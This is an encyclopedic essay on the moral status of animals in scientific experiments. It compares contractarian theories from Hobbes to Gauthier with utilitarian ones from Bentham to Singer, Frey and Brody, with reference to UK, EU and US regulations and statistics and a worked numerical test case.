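# Animal experiments and the idea that ethics settles conflicts of interest among humans

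## The question and the terms it uses

Animal experiments are scientific procedures on living animals. Governments allow many experiments that cause pain, illness or death when the expected benefit is large enough. They do not allow researchers to do the same to humans who cannot consent, even those who understand no more of what is happening to them than an ape would. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, justifies the difference.

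Some arguments about animal experiments start from the view that ethics exists to settle conflicts of interest among beings who live together. Those who can negotiate may settle their conflicts by agreeing on rules. If that is all ethics does, a mouse has no part in it, because a mouse cannot agree to anything. Consequentialists reply that a being counts according to how much it can be harmed, whether or not it can negotiate. The dispute goes back to David Hume and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Much of it is about who belongs to the community that makes the rules, whether it is the human species, the individuals who can negotiate, or some wider group in which some members speak for others.

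### What the law permits

British law shows the contrast. The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act* (1986) protects "any living vertebrate other than man", as well as octopuses and other cephalopods. A scientist needs a licence for any procedure that might cause such an animal at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as inserting a needle does. Before licensing a project, the Secretary of State must carry out a harm-benefit analysis, weighing the expected harm to the animals against the expected benefits of the work. A project expected to cause severe suffering can still be licensed, but the Secretary of State must assess the harm and the results afterwards.

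The *Mental Capacity Act* (2005) sets very different terms for research on people in England and Wales who lack the capacity to consent (separate regulations cover trials of medicines). The research must concern a condition that impairs the person's mind or brain, or the treatment of that condition. Researchers must have good reason to think that they could not do it as effectively with people who can consent. The research must also either offer the person a benefit in proportion to its burdens or seek knowledge about the condition at a risk that is likely to be negligible. The researcher has to consult someone who looks after the person unpaid or takes an interest in their welfare, and must leave the person out if that adviser thinks the person would have refused. If the person shows signs of resistance, the researcher must stop, unless what the person is resisting is meant to protect them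 or ease their pain. Throughout, researchers must assume that the person's interests outweigh those of science and society, whereas the law on animal experiments requires officials to weigh the mouse's suffering against the good of others.

These protections do not depend on how much the person understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* points out that they cover people who are no better able than other primates to grasp the aims of a study or to consent to it. Philosophers who make this comparison usually have chimpanzees in mind, but in Britain the 1986 Act has barred the Secretary of State since 2013 from licensing any procedure on a great ape. Monkeys have extra safeguards but no such ban. The legal line therefore does not exactly follow the boundary of the human species, and a defender of present practice has to explain why the law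 rules out experiments on great apes as well as why it allows them on other animals.

### How many animals, and the 3Rs

Scientists in Great Britain carried out 2.54 million procedures on living animals in 2025, the lowest annual figure under the 1986 Act, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026). The number of animals was slightly lower, because a laboratory can use the same animal twice; 2.46 million of the procedures were on animals used for the first time. Nearly half of the procedures, 1.22 million, were for creating and breeding genetically altered animals. The other 1.32 million were experiments, of which 56% used mice, 2,236 used monkeys, and about 1% were severe.

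The European Union counts differently. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals in procedures* (2026) gives a total of 7.97 million animals used for the first time in 2023, including Norway but excluding the breeding of genetically altered lines. Without Norway, the total is 6.42 million, according to the European Animal Research Association's *The 2023 EU figures on the number of animals used in research*. Mice made up 45% of the larger total and fish 35%. Just under 9% of all uses were severe, a much higher share than in Britain. The 4,392 primates included no great apes.

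The United States total, collected by the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), is the least informative of the three. APHIS's *Annual Report Summary* (2026) lists 751,355 animals for fiscal year 2025, including 121,381 that laboratories held but did not use. But APHIS's *Research Facility Annual Usage Summary Report* restricts the count to animals covered by the Animal Welfare Act. The Act's definition of "animal", in the text on govinfo, includes only warm-blooded species and excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research, which make up most of the animals in European laboratories. The true American number must be far larger, but the official figures cannot show by how much.

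Regulators who permit these experiments also try to limit them, chiefly through the 3Rs, which William Russell and Rex Burch set out in 1959. NC3Rs' *The 3Rs*, from the British national body for the subject, defines them as follows:

- **Replacement** means avoiding animals where scientists would otherwise have used them, for instance by working with cell cultures, computer models or human volunteers.
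- **Reduction** means using as few animals as the scientific aims allow. Scanning one animal repeatedly, instead of killing a fresh group at each stage, is an example.
- **Refinement** means keeping pain, suffering, distress and lasting harm to a minimum, through anaesthesia, better housing or training that makes an animal less afraid of a procedure.

The 3Rs have all been part of the 1986 Act since 2013. Each takes the aims of the research as given. A scientist must replace animals where a satisfactory alternative exists, and must reduce the number used only as far as the objectives allow. The 3Rs therefore govern how to do an experiment and give little guidance on whether its aims are worth an animal's life, which is why people with opposed views of animals can all endorse them.

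### Standing, contracts and consequences

A being has *moral standing* if others must take its interests into account for its own sake. Suppose it is wrong to break a dog's leg. If it is wrong because of what the injury does to the dog, the dog has standing. If it is wrong only because it upsets the owner, or makes the person who does it more likely to hurt people, the duty is an *indirect duty*, which concerns an animal but is based on the interests of persons. A theory that denies animals standing can still imply that cruelty to them is wrong, and most such theories do.

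The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two conceptions of moral standing, one on which it comes in degrees and one on which it depends on crossing a threshold. For a utilitarian, a being matters in proportion to the strength, character and number of its interests, and it can have claims on others without owing anyone anything. Many other philosophers hold that everyone above a threshold has the same full status. Some add that we can owe duties only to beings that can owe duties themselves. This condition suits people who think of ethics as an agreement, but it excludes infants and young children, so its defenders need some further account of why nobody may experiment on a baby.

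The dispute involves three families of theory. *Contractarianism* is the view that moral rules are the terms self-interested agents would accept for mutual advantage, so someone with nothing to offer and no power to cause trouble has little to bargain with. *Contractualism* is the view that moral rules are those that agents seeking fair agreement would accept, or could not reasonably reject. These agents want terms they can justify to one another, so weakness alone does not exclude anyone. Both theories begin with parties who can agree, and so both raise the question of how to treat a being that cannot. *Consequentialism*, which does not begin with agreement, is the view that an act or rule is right or wrong according to how good its results are for all affected, including a mouse in pain.

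The *negotiating community* is the set of beings who can propose, accept and keep terms for living together. An animal that could signal an offer but not keep a bargain would not belong to it.

### Four claims that look like one

Someone who remarks that ethics settles conflicts of interest among humans, and that animal experiments therefore raise no moral problem, has made at least four claims:

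1. Ethics exists to settle conflicts among beings who can negotiate.
2. Only beings who can negotiate have moral standing.
3. The community whose members have standing is the human species.
4. Animals may therefore be used in experiments.

Claim (1) is about what ethics is for, and claim (2) is about whom it covers. A practice can serve people who did not help create it. Courts exist to settle disputes between parties who can bring a case, but they also hear claims that adults bring on behalf of infants. Someone could accept (1) in full and still think that negotiators can, or should, extend standing to others.

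Claims (2) and (3) are easy to confuse, because nearly every negotiator anyone has met is human. They give different lists all the same:

| Being | Standing if only negotiators count (2) | Standing if the community is the human species (3) |
|---|---|---|
| An adult human who can negotiate | Yes | Yes |
| An ape or an alien who can negotiate | Yes | No |
| A human who can never negotiate | No | Yes |
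| A mouse | No | No |

The two middle rows matter most to the argument. Whether any actual ape belongs in the second row is a factual matter, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If bargaining is what counts, the species of the bargainer is irrelevant. On the same assumption, being human does not by itself protect the person in the third row. Someone who appeals to (3) to protect that person is no longer relying on negotiation, but on what philosophers call a *species-membership view*, on which belonging to the human species is enough for full moral standing, whatever the individual's capacities. That view may be right, but it needs its own defence, and the idea that ethics is a settlement among bargainers does not supply one.

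Claim (4) does not follow from any of the others without further premises. Negotiators who deny mice any standing might still agree to forbid experiments on them, out of affection or because they fear what cruelty does to people. A consequentialist who rejects both (2) and (3) might approve an experiment if its benefits are large enough. So a person's view of who has standing does not determine whether they approve of animal experiments.

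### The species overlap argument

The human being in the third row is the starting point of the best-known argument in this field. Most of the literature calls it the "argument from marginal cases", a name that treats some people as marginal humans. "Species overlap argument" is kinder and also more accurate, since the reasoning concerns the overlap between human and animal capacities. It holds that any capacity all humans have is shared by some animals, and that any capacity all animals lack is also lacked by some humans. Those two statements come to the same thing, which serves here as the first premise:

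1. No capacity belongs to every human being and to no animal.
2. Protection from harmful experiments rests on a single capacity of the individual: whoever has the capacity has the protection, and whoever lacks it does not.
3. Every human being has this protection.
4. So every human being has the capacity on which protection rests (from 2 and 3).
5. So some animals have it too, and harmful experiments on those animals are wrong (from 1, 2 and 4).

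The argument is valid, but it leaves open which animals it protects. If the capacity is the ability to feel pain, mice are very likely protected. If it is something more demanding that all humans nonetheless have, few animals might be protected. The capacity can't be the ability to negotiate, because some humans lack that ability and premise 3 protects them anyway.

Most critics reject premise 2, arguing that a human being's protection rests on something other than the individual's own capacities. One could also reject premise 3, but the result is alarming. Philosophers who devised arguments of this kind mostly wanted to challenge the treatment of animals or fetuses. But a reader who is surer that animal experiments are acceptable than that premise 3 is true can reason backwards and conclude that some disabled people have weaker claims than everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy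 calls this effect "philosophical blowback".

Premise 1 is partly a factual claim about people, and it is also contested. The philosopher Eva Kittay argues that we have no reason to assume any human being wholly lacks the relevant capacities. Jeff McMahan answers that some very probably do, since the brain develops continuously before and after birth and development can stop at any point. Even if McMahan is right, it is very hard to establish that a particular person lacks a capacity, especially if that person does not speak. The encyclopedia therefore stipulates a category, "radical cognitive disability", without asserting that any given individual falls into it. Disability scholars object that readers will apply such descriptions to real people whatever the author stipulates. The objection is fair, and such a description should never replace a diagnosis.

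### A test case

Theories that sound alike in general terms can come apart over a single example with fixed numbers. The numbers in this one are invented.

A and B are adults who can negotiate. Each has a welfare of 2 when living alone. If they cooperate, they produce 10 in total and get 5 each. C, a third being, has a welfare of 4 and cannot consent. An experiment on C would give A and B 3 more between them and would lower C's welfare to 0.

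| | A and B together | C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B live apart | 4 | 4 |
| A and B cooperate | 10 | 4 |
| A and B cooperate and experiment on C | 13 | 0 |

C is first a mouse, then a chimpanzee, and then a human being whose capacities match the chimpanzee's. This human being is defined by stipulation, like the encyclopedia's category, and doesn't represent any actual person.

The example is simpler than any real experiment. A and B are certain to gain, whereas medical research often produces no benefits and spreads those it does produce over many people. It is also artificial to give C the same loss whether C is a mouse, a chimpanzee or a human being, since many people would say that a mouse has less to lose than a chimpanzee. But because the loss is equal, anyone who would allow the experiment on the mouse and forbid it on the human being needs a reason other than the amount of harm.

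## Morality as a bargain for mutual advantage: Hume (1751) to Gauthier (1986)

One possible reason for limiting ethics to conflicts among humans is that we cannot make bargains with animals. Thomas Hobbes held this view in "Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines people living without a government, where each has a right to anything that might help keep him alive, including other people's bodies. They can escape this state of war if each gives up part of that right on condition that the others do too. For Hobbes, injustice is reclaiming a right one has given up. He argues that we cannot make a covenant with animals because they do not understand our speech and so can neither accept a right from us nor transfer one to us.

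Hobbes does allow that a person may give up a right as a gift, getting none in return, and one of the motives he lists is to "deliver his mind from the pain of compassion". People who pity animals could therefore agree among themselves to spare them, but no animal could demand this as its due. Later in *Leviathan* he applies the same reasoning to some humans. He writes that the law does not bind children, "natural fools" or the mad any more than it binds beasts, because they never had the power to make a covenant, although he lets guardians act in their name.

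### Hume's powerless creatures

A century later David Hume also put animals outside justice, but for a different reason, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). By justice he mainly means the rules of property and promising, and he argues that they exist only because they are useful. Nobody would bother with property if nature supplied everything anyone could want, or if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves. In a shipwreck or a famine the rules lapse, because keeping them would no longer save anyone. Justice suits the conditions between these extremes, where goods are limited, people are somewhat selfish, and all of them can gain by restraint.

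Hume then imagines a species living among us that is rational but so weak, in body and mind, that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He writes that the "laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat such beings gently, but that we would not be bound by justice towards them, and they could own nothing. We could take what they have without suffering any harm, so a rule against taking it would be useless to us. He thinks this is plainly our situation with regard to animals, and leaves it to others to decide how far animals can reason.

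Hume's creatures are rational, so they could presumably understand an offer and keep a promise, which would put them in the negotiating community. Hume excludes them anyway because they have no power. A person who cites Hume to exclude the mouse is therefore relying on the mouse's weakness, not its inability to talk. Hume knew that humans can be weak too. He next says that the superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, and made Europeans throw off justice and even humanity. The wording suggests he thought this a mistake, though he shared the prejudice behind it. In many nations, he adds, men reduce women to similar slavery, but women are commonly able to break up the men's confederacy.

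The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), points out that Hume's earlier *Treatise* had made justice depend only on moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. She argues that he added the third condition, rough equality, with women in mind. She also objects that Hume seems to assume rules will not cover those who had no part in making them, since children make no laws but can still hold rights under the laws that adults agree on. On her more charitable reading, he means only that the powerless cannot depend on the rules to protect them.

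Animals can still matter in Hume's ethics, because justice is only one virtue in it and humanity is another. If the laws of humanity bind us to treat an animal gently because of what rough treatment does to it, then the animal has moral standing in the sense used here, though it has no rights. Hume gives no measure for weighing gentleness against human benefit, but it is hard to see how reducing C's welfare from 4 to 0 could count as gentle usage. So Hume supports the view that *justice* settles conflicts among rough equals, which is much narrower than the view that ethics does.

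### Narveson's self-interested agents

In *Animal Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson (1977) put forward a version that does not use humanity as a foundation. The essay, which also appeared in Polish as *Czy zwierzętom przysługują prawa* (1980), reviews two books in favour of animals, Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* and an anthology that Singer edited with Tom Regan. Narveson agrees with them that belonging to a biological species has no moral weight in itself, but he thinks there may be another way to leave animals out.

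Suppose that every rational being tries to satisfy its own desires, whatever they are. Such a being has to deal with animals, since they can be dangerous or good to eat, but it gains little by working out what it would be rational for an animal to do, because the animal will not act on the answer. Other rational beings probably will, so it has reason to make long-term commitments with them, in which each limits its conduct if the others do too. A right, on this account, is a claim that I have reason to press and you have reason to grant, because you want me to respect the same claim when you make it. Narveson argues that an animal, however much it might benefit from such an arrangement, lacks the mental capacity to threaten us if we ignore its claims or to make its own restraint depend on ours.

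Narveson does not deny that animals suffer, but he rejects the idea that their suffering matters morally, and calls this position honest and plainly ruthless. He offers several answers to the objection that some humans cannot bargain either. Nearly everyone wants their own children to be safe and would gain nothing from being allowed to harm other people's. We also want other people's children to grow up into useful adults rather than criminals. We have reason to protect people with severe mental impairments because we might become impaired ourselves and because their rational relatives care about them. He adds that we give up little by extending our sympathies slightly further on the basis of a superficial resemblance or even species.

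These answers protect most people, but they can fail to protect the human version of C. C's impairments are lifelong, so A and B could not come to share C's condition through accident or old age. A or B might have a child like C, and would then want that child to be safe. But if C has no relatives, and A and B intend to have no more children, C's only protection is the loose sympathy that Narveson himself describes as the only non-rational element in the arrangement. Dale Jamieson (1981), in *Rational Egoism and Animal Rights*, replied that the theory secures a principled indifference to animals only by making possible a principled indifference to such humans.

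Narveson was less committed to the argument than his later reputation might suggest. He says he is writing against his own earlier utilitarian leanings, and that by utilitarian standards he finds Singer's case against typical animal experiments completely crushing. Near the end he remarks that if we have to adopt such an unpleasant theory to defend our attachment to filet mignon, that may be a reason to give up the filet mignon.

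### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) gave an account of the terms rational bargainers would accept, something Narveson had only sketched. Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to accept moral limits even if they have no fellow feeling. He argued that someone disposed to keep agreements with others who keep theirs will do better over time than a known cheat, because they will get opportunities to cooperate that the cheat will not.

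His bargainers begin from the *no-agreement point*, which is what each would have without the bargain. In the test case that is 2 for A and 2 for B. If they cooperate they produce 10, which leaves a surplus of 6 to divide. Each party's greatest claim is the most it could ask for while leaving the other no worse off than without an agreement. For both A and B this is 10 − 2 = 8. They cannot both have 8 out of 10, so they have to make concessions.

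Gauthier measures a concession against what the party had to gain:

relative concession = (greatest claim − share received) / (greatest claim − no-agreement payoff)

A party's relative concession ranges from 0, if it gets its whole claim, to 1, if it gains nothing from the agreement. Gauthier argues that rational bargainers will choose the division that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible, since nobody has reason to concede more than someone else would have to. If A took 6 and B took 4, A would concede one third and B two thirds. An even split lowers the larger concession to one half, and any other division would raise it.

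Now let A and B consider the experiment on C, which would raise their total to 13.

| | A and B cooperate | A and B cooperate and experiment on C |
|---|---|---|
| Total for A and B | 10 | 13 |
| No-agreement payoff, each | 2 | 2 |
| Greatest claim, each | 8 | 11 |
| Share received, each | 5 | 6.5 |
| Relative concession, each | (8 − 5) / (8 − 2) = 1/2 | (11 − 6.5) / (11 − 2) = 1/2 |
| C's welfare | 4 | 0 |

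The second bargain is as fair between A and B as the first, and it gives each of them 1.5 more. C's welfare is listed in the last row of the table, but the calculation doesn't include it.

The bargain includes the experiment only because C is excluded. If C were a party, it would refuse any terms that left it with less than the 4 it has without an agreement. A and B would have to give it at least 4 of the 13 they produce, which would leave them with 9 at most. They can have 10 by leaving C alone, so they would not agree to the experiment.

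C is excluded because A and B have no reason to care about its interests. It adds nothing to the 10 that they produce, and it has nothing to withhold from them if they harm it. Its inability to consent can't be the whole explanation because, as Eggers points out in *A challenge to contractarianism*, modern contractarians such as Gauthier have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind. Nobody has to sign anything, and we can work out well enough what C would say if it could speak for its own interests. Gauthier's reason for excluding C is closer to Hume's than to Hobbes's.

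Gauthier's version of John Locke's proviso gives A and B no reason to spare C. It forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's, and the experiment does this to C. But Gauthier defends the proviso as a condition of willing cooperation, since people will not readily make terms with someone who has just robbed them and wants to count the stolen goods as part of his starting point. A and B do not expect to cooperate with C, so this defence does not apply to their treatment of it. Gauthier similarly says that humans benefit from their dealings with horses but do not cooperate with them, and that a much stronger party may gain most by coercion.

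This reasoning does not depend on C's species. If C can neither contribute nor retaliate, the numbers are the same whether C is a chimpanzee or a human being. Gauthier accepts this, writing that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". In a footnote he complains that talk of helping disabled people to live productive lives hides an awkward issue when the help costs more than they could ever produce. Without recommending experiments on anyone, he argues that people who protect those unable to take part in cooperation do so out of feeling, and that the theory gives a person without that feeling no reason to join in.

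### When one of the bargainers cares

Most people do have the feeling, and the test case can include it. Suppose A is fond of C and loses 5 in welfare if anyone harms it. The experiment still produces 13, but A's distress reduces the joint total to 8, which is less than the 10 that A and B get without it. B cannot win A's consent by offering a larger share either. B will not accept less than the 5 he already has, so A could receive at most 8 in goods, worth only 3 to A after the distress, and two self-interested bargainers will now leave C alone.

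They will do so for a mouse that A is fond of as readily as for a human being, and C's own loss still plays no part. The outcome depends on whether A's distress exceeds 3, the amount that the experiment adds. If A minded only enough to lose 2, the joint total would be 11 and the experiment would go ahead. Under Gauthier's formula, A would get 7.5 in goods and B 5.5, leaving each with a welfare of 5.5 after A's distress is subtracted. The 2 extra units compensate A for what happens to C, while C gets nothing.

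Gauthier assumes that the parties to the bargain take no interest in one another's interests, partly because he thinks fellow feeling leaves people open to exploitation. If B knows that A loves C, B can threaten C to get a larger share from A. A contractarian who wants to protect animals through human affection has to explain why affection should count in the bargain if threats that exploit it are ruled out.

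The economist Robin Hanson's "dealism" is an informal relative of these theories. He suggests that policy advisers can set aside the question of what is morally right and help others find deals that all of them would accept. Concern for animals would then count as one of the things people in the deal happen to want, like A's fondness for C.

### Who makes the rules and whom they are for

Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argues that the social contract tradition conflates the question of who designs a society's principles with the question of whom those principles are for. Only beings with fairly advanced mental abilities can design principles, but they could design them for others too, including people with severe cognitive impairments and animals, as primary subjects of justice. Nussbaum does not think compassion is an adequate substitute for justice, because someone can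 feel compassion for an animal that nobody has wronged, such as one with a natural disease. She wants to be able to say that a person who mistreats an animal wrongs it.

Baier had made much the same point about children, and it is decisive against anyone who moves directly from "only negotiators can make the rules" to "the rules protect only negotiators". Gauthier has an answer, however. He set out to show that even people with no sympathy have reason to obey moral rules, because they gain from other people's obedience. Such people gain nothing from a rule for C's benefit. Nussbaum can reply that a theory of justice need not persuade people without sympathy, and her main target, John Rawls, did not try to. The disagreement is then about whether just rules must benefit the people who obey them. If they must, the exclusion of C follows from the theory and is not a mistake in reasoning. But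 the theory then excludes the human C as well, and few people who appeal to negotiation to defend animal experiments would accept that.

### Ways to widen the bargain

Several philosophers have tried to keep the social contract without excluding those who cannot bargain. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis, in *Justice through Trust* (2005), suggest modeling the contract on building trust rather than on bargaining. People who cannot negotiate can still trust others and rely on them, and everyone is better off in a society where the strong do not exploit the weak, since everyone is weak at some time. In the test case, B might see what A is willing to do to C and wonder what A would do to B if B had a stroke. If the loss of trust left the two of them worse off by more than 3, they would have a selfish reason to spare C.

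The proposal works best when C is human, because B can then see himself in C's place. It is weaker when C is a chimpanzee, and B is unlikely to conclude anything about his own safety from what A does to a mouse. This would give a contractarian some reason to treat the human and the chimpanzee differently, but the reason is a fact about B's fears. If trust itself matters, and not just its usefulness to A and B, then some animals may qualify. A laboratory dog can learn to trust its handler, though it is doubtful that a mouse can trust anyone.

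Matthew Taylor (2014), in *Grounding Animal Rights in Mutual Advantage Contractarianism*, keeps the selfish bargain and argues that some animals are already in it. On his account, a being earns rights by being able to respond to how others behave, impose a loss on them when they behave badly, and make that loss larger than what they gain. Refusing a benefit counts as imposing a loss. A dog that sulks, stops guarding the house or bites can meet these conditions. A mosquito can't, because it bites people regardless of how they treat it. To qualify, C would have to be able to make A and B lose more than 3 if they experimented on it, and to refrain if they did not.

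A laboratory animal rarely has that power. Researchers can confine it, and most procedures do not need its goodwill. Taylor accepts that, as a result, even a dog has no rights once it is used in an experiment whose expected benefits outweigh the disadvantages, although it keeps a right not to be used in experiments that fail that test. He adds a "protectorate status" for beings that rights-holders want to protect, such as infants and pets. This duty is indirect because people owe it to the protector. He thinks that widespread disgust at cruelty is enough to protect all animals from pointless harm, but not from harm necessary for some benefit. This protection is close to what Britain's 1986 Act already requires, and it would not stop A and B.

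In *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, Andrew Cohen (2008) goes further and argues that contractors can owe the duty to the animal itself. He borrows Christopher Morris's distinction between primary moral standing, which belongs to beings that can agree to mutual restraint, and secondary moral standing. If enough contractors care about some other being, they can insist on rules that give it secondary standing, after which people owe it consideration directly. Cohen thinks infants and many animals can have standing in this way. The contractors' fondness for an animal would explain why the rule exists, but a person who broke the rule would wrong the animal as well as the contractors.

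This improves on protecting C by way of A's hurt feelings, because it lets a contractarian say that cruelty wrongs the animal. But secondary standing can vary in how many people it binds, which of the animal's interests it protects and how strictly, depending on what the contractors want. Cohen expects them to favour humans and to discount the welfare of some or all animals. He suggests that people may owe nothing directly to the Gila monster, a venomous lizard whose saliva has yielded compounds for treating diabetes, and still have reason to forbid its pointless destruction because it is useful to them. The terms can also change as the contractors change, so if A stops caring about C and nobody else takes up its cause, C may lose its standing even though C itself has not changed.

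In a later article, *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016), Cohen openly defends unequal standing. He argues that contractarianism is more inclusive than its critics, and sometimes Gauthier himself, suggest. It can support equal standing for human persons in some respects and "decent treatment" for many animals, while still giving some beings more standing than others. He denies that such grading has to license oppression. Any standing at all would give the mouse more than Gauthier's theory does. A contractarian can also give the human C more protection than a chimpanzee with the same capacities if the contractors care more about humans, as most of them surely do. But that extra protection comes from their partiality, and contractors who cared equally about both would have no reason, on this theory, to experiment on the chimpanzee and spare the human.

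## Adding up harms and benefits: Bentham (1789) to today's licensing rules

On the contractarian theories, C's loss matters only if someone with a part in the bargain minds it. Jeremy Bentham thought that suffering matters whether or not anyone else minds it. In a footnote to chapter 17 of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he asked why the law should leave animals at the mercy of anyone who wanted to torment them. He argued that the reason could not be their lack of reason or speech, since a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby and easier to communicate with. For him, the question was "Can they suffer?" Hobbes had ruled out covenants with animals because they do not understand our speech, but an animal can suffer without understanding speech.

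In a letter to the *Morning Chronicle* in 1825, Bentham wrote that he had no objection to causing dogs pain in a medical experiment if it had a definite aim, useful to mankind, and a fair prospect of achieving it. Without such a prospect, he objected strongly. Officials who license animal experiments today use much the same criteria.

Bentham's theory was utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism. It measures results by adding up the welfare of everyone affected. Later utilitarians continued to count animals. Bass (2012), in *Lives in the Balance*, recalls that John Stuart Mill equated dismissing animals' pleasures and pains with believing that feudal lords need not consider their serfs.

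### Equal consideration and equal treatment

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer took up Bentham's question in a 1973 essay for *The New York Review of Books*. He argued that we must count a being's suffering equally with similar suffering in any other being, as far as we can compare the two. This is the *principle of equal consideration of interests*. Singer built *Animal Liberation* (1975) on it and kept it in the revised edition, *Animal Liberation Now* (2023). He calls the refusal to apply the principle across species "speciesism", by analogy with racism and sexism.

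Giving interests equal weight can still mean treating individuals differently. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, compare a person and a cat who both have to stay inside one house. Both are worse off, but the person probably loses more, because a person's plans and relationships need more freedom of movement than a cat's. A person usually loses more by dying, too. So a utilitarian can hold that it is generally worse to confine or kill a human being than a cat. But if the person and the cat are both in moderate pain for an hour, the cat's pain counts as much as the person's.

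Singer applies similar reasoning to experiments. If scientists kidnapped adults from public parks for painful research, people would become afraid to go to parks, which would add to the harm. Animals would not dread the experiments in advance. A utilitarian therefore has some reason to use a mouse rather than an ordinary adult, and this reason does not depend on species. Singer points out that it is equally a reason to use human infants or people with severe cognitive impairments, who would not dread the experiments in advance either.

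### Singer's test and Frey's dilemma

Researchers often defend an experiment by the number of lives it might save. Singer (1974), in *All Animals Are Equal*, asks whether they would perform it on an orphaned human infant if that were the only way to save those lives. He specifies an orphan to leave the feelings of parents out of it. If they would not, even though the animal is at least as sensitive to pain and as aware of what is happening to it, Singer concludes that they are biased towards their own species. The test does not forbid any particular experiment, because a researcher who would also use the infant passes it.

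Francis and Norman (1978), in *Some Animals Are More Equal than Others*, object that infants are a poor comparison. By the age of three, a normal child has far surpassed any other primate in language and reasoning. They also doubt Singer's claim that, apart from their potential, even younger infants have no characteristic to a higher degree than adult animals do. This may be a good reply about infants, but it does not address the human version of C, whose capacities match a chimpanzee's for life.

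In a 2006 BBC documentary, the neurosurgeon Tipu Aziz told Singer that research on Parkinson's disease had used about 100 monkeys and helped about 40,000 people. Singer replied that he could see this research as justifiable, provided there was no other way to get the knowledge. He opposes most animal research because he thinks few experiments have benefits close to that scale.

In *Vivisection, morals and medicine* (1983), the philosopher R. G. Frey argued that people who think the benefits can justify painful experiments on animals face a choice. They must either explain why every human life, however low its quality, should be exempt when animal lives are not, or accept that a large enough benefit could justify such experiments on some humans. They can avoid this choice only by opposing painful experiments on animals altogether. Frey could not find such an explanation and did not want to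 give up the medical benefits, so he accepted that some humans could in principle be used.

Frey (1997), in *Moral community and animal research in medicine*, holds that the value of a life depends on its quality, which in turn depends on its richness. An ordinary adult's life is normally richer than a mouse's, so the mouse should normally be the subject. But the same standard would sometimes select a human being with a low quality of life ahead of an animal with a higher one. Frey defended animal research, yet he openly states this alarming conclusion, which can be drawn from the species overlap argument.

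Singer and Frey both say that side effects count against experiments on humans. Relatives would grieve, other people would be outraged, and people with similar impairments, or their carers, would be afraid. These are real harms, and a utilitarian must include them. But they would no longer protect the human C if the experiment were secret or the public became indifferent. It is also odd to say that the main objection to experimenting on someone who cannot consent is the upset it would cause everyone else. Most people's conviction that it is wrong does not seem to depend on an estimate of the outrage.

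### The sum for C

In the test case, the experiment raises the combined welfare of A and B by 3 and lowers C's by 4. Total welfare falls from 14 to 13, so a utilitarian rejects the experiment. C's species doesn't affect the total, because C loses 4 whatever the species.

To see what would change the verdict, let *b* be the benefit to A and B, *p* the probability that it arrives, and *w* the weight given to C's loss, where 1 is full weight. The experiment passes if

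*p* × *b* > *w* × 4

If the benefit is guaranteed and the harm gets full weight (*w* = 1), the experiment passes only if *b* exceeds 4. If the guaranteed benefit is only 3, *w* must be below 0.75. If the benefit has a 50% chance of occurring and the harm gets full weight, *b* must exceed 8.

| Assumptions | Expected benefit | Weighted loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of 3, certain; full weight | 3 | 4 | Fails |
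| Benefit of 3, certain; half weight | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| Benefit of 3, one-half chance; half weight | 1.5 | 2 | Fails |
| Benefit of 9, one-half chance; full weight | 4.5 | 4 | Passes |

A utilitarian wants the best available option, so as DeGrazia and Millum point out, the experiment must also have a higher expected net benefit than any reasonable alternative. Suppose a study using cell cultures would give A and B a total benefit of 2 with no harm to anyone. The experiment on C would add only 1 to that, so it would be worth doing only if *w* were below 0.25, and giving C's loss half weight would no longer be enough to justify it.

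Nobody has these numbers in real cases. *Animal Ethics and Animal Experimentation* identifies comparing suffering across species as the main difficulty for a utilitarian approach. The formula can still help show where people disagree. Two people who reach opposite verdicts on an experiment may disagree about how likely it is to help patients, how much it hurts the animal, or how much the animal's pain matters, and only the last is a disagreement about ethics.

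### A discount for animals

Many defenders of research want a value of *w* between 0 and 1, and the American bioethicist Baruch Brody tried to justify one. The course notes *10.28 Defending Animal Research* (2020) contrast his proposal with *lexical priority*, under which every human interest, however slight, comes before any animal interest. Brody preferred to discount animals' interests and then weigh them against those of humans. The notes use a discount of 50% as an example. At that rate, A and B could experiment on the chimpanzee, since 3 is more than 2, but not on the human being, whose loss still counts in full.

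In a passage quoted in *The Discounting Defense of Animal Research* (Sebo 2015), Brody suggests that humans may favour humans as parents favour their own children. He argues that there is a reason why my children's interests should count for more *for me*, but none why they should count for more than other children's from an impartial point of view. Likewise, he does not claim that humans matter more from that point of view. By the same reasoning, intelligent aliens could discount our interests in their own laboratories, and we could not object that they were making a moral mistake.

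He also doesn't specify a discount rate. Sebo notes that a 98% discount would permit much current animal research and a 2% discount very little, and that the discounts philosophers find plausible elsewhere are usually much nearer to 2%. In the test case, a 2% discount reduces C's loss from 4 to 3.92, and the experiment still fails.

Sebo then argues that the usual reasons for discounting anyone's interests do not apply to laboratory animals. We may give less weight to people who are already better off, but a laboratory mouse is not better off than we are. Parents can concentrate on their own children because other children have parents too, but nobody else is looking after the mouse. Helping all the animals in the world might be too demanding, but laboratories could avoid most of their burden by not breeding animals. Uncertainty, if anything, favours the animals, because an experiment is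 almost certain to harm them and may help nobody.

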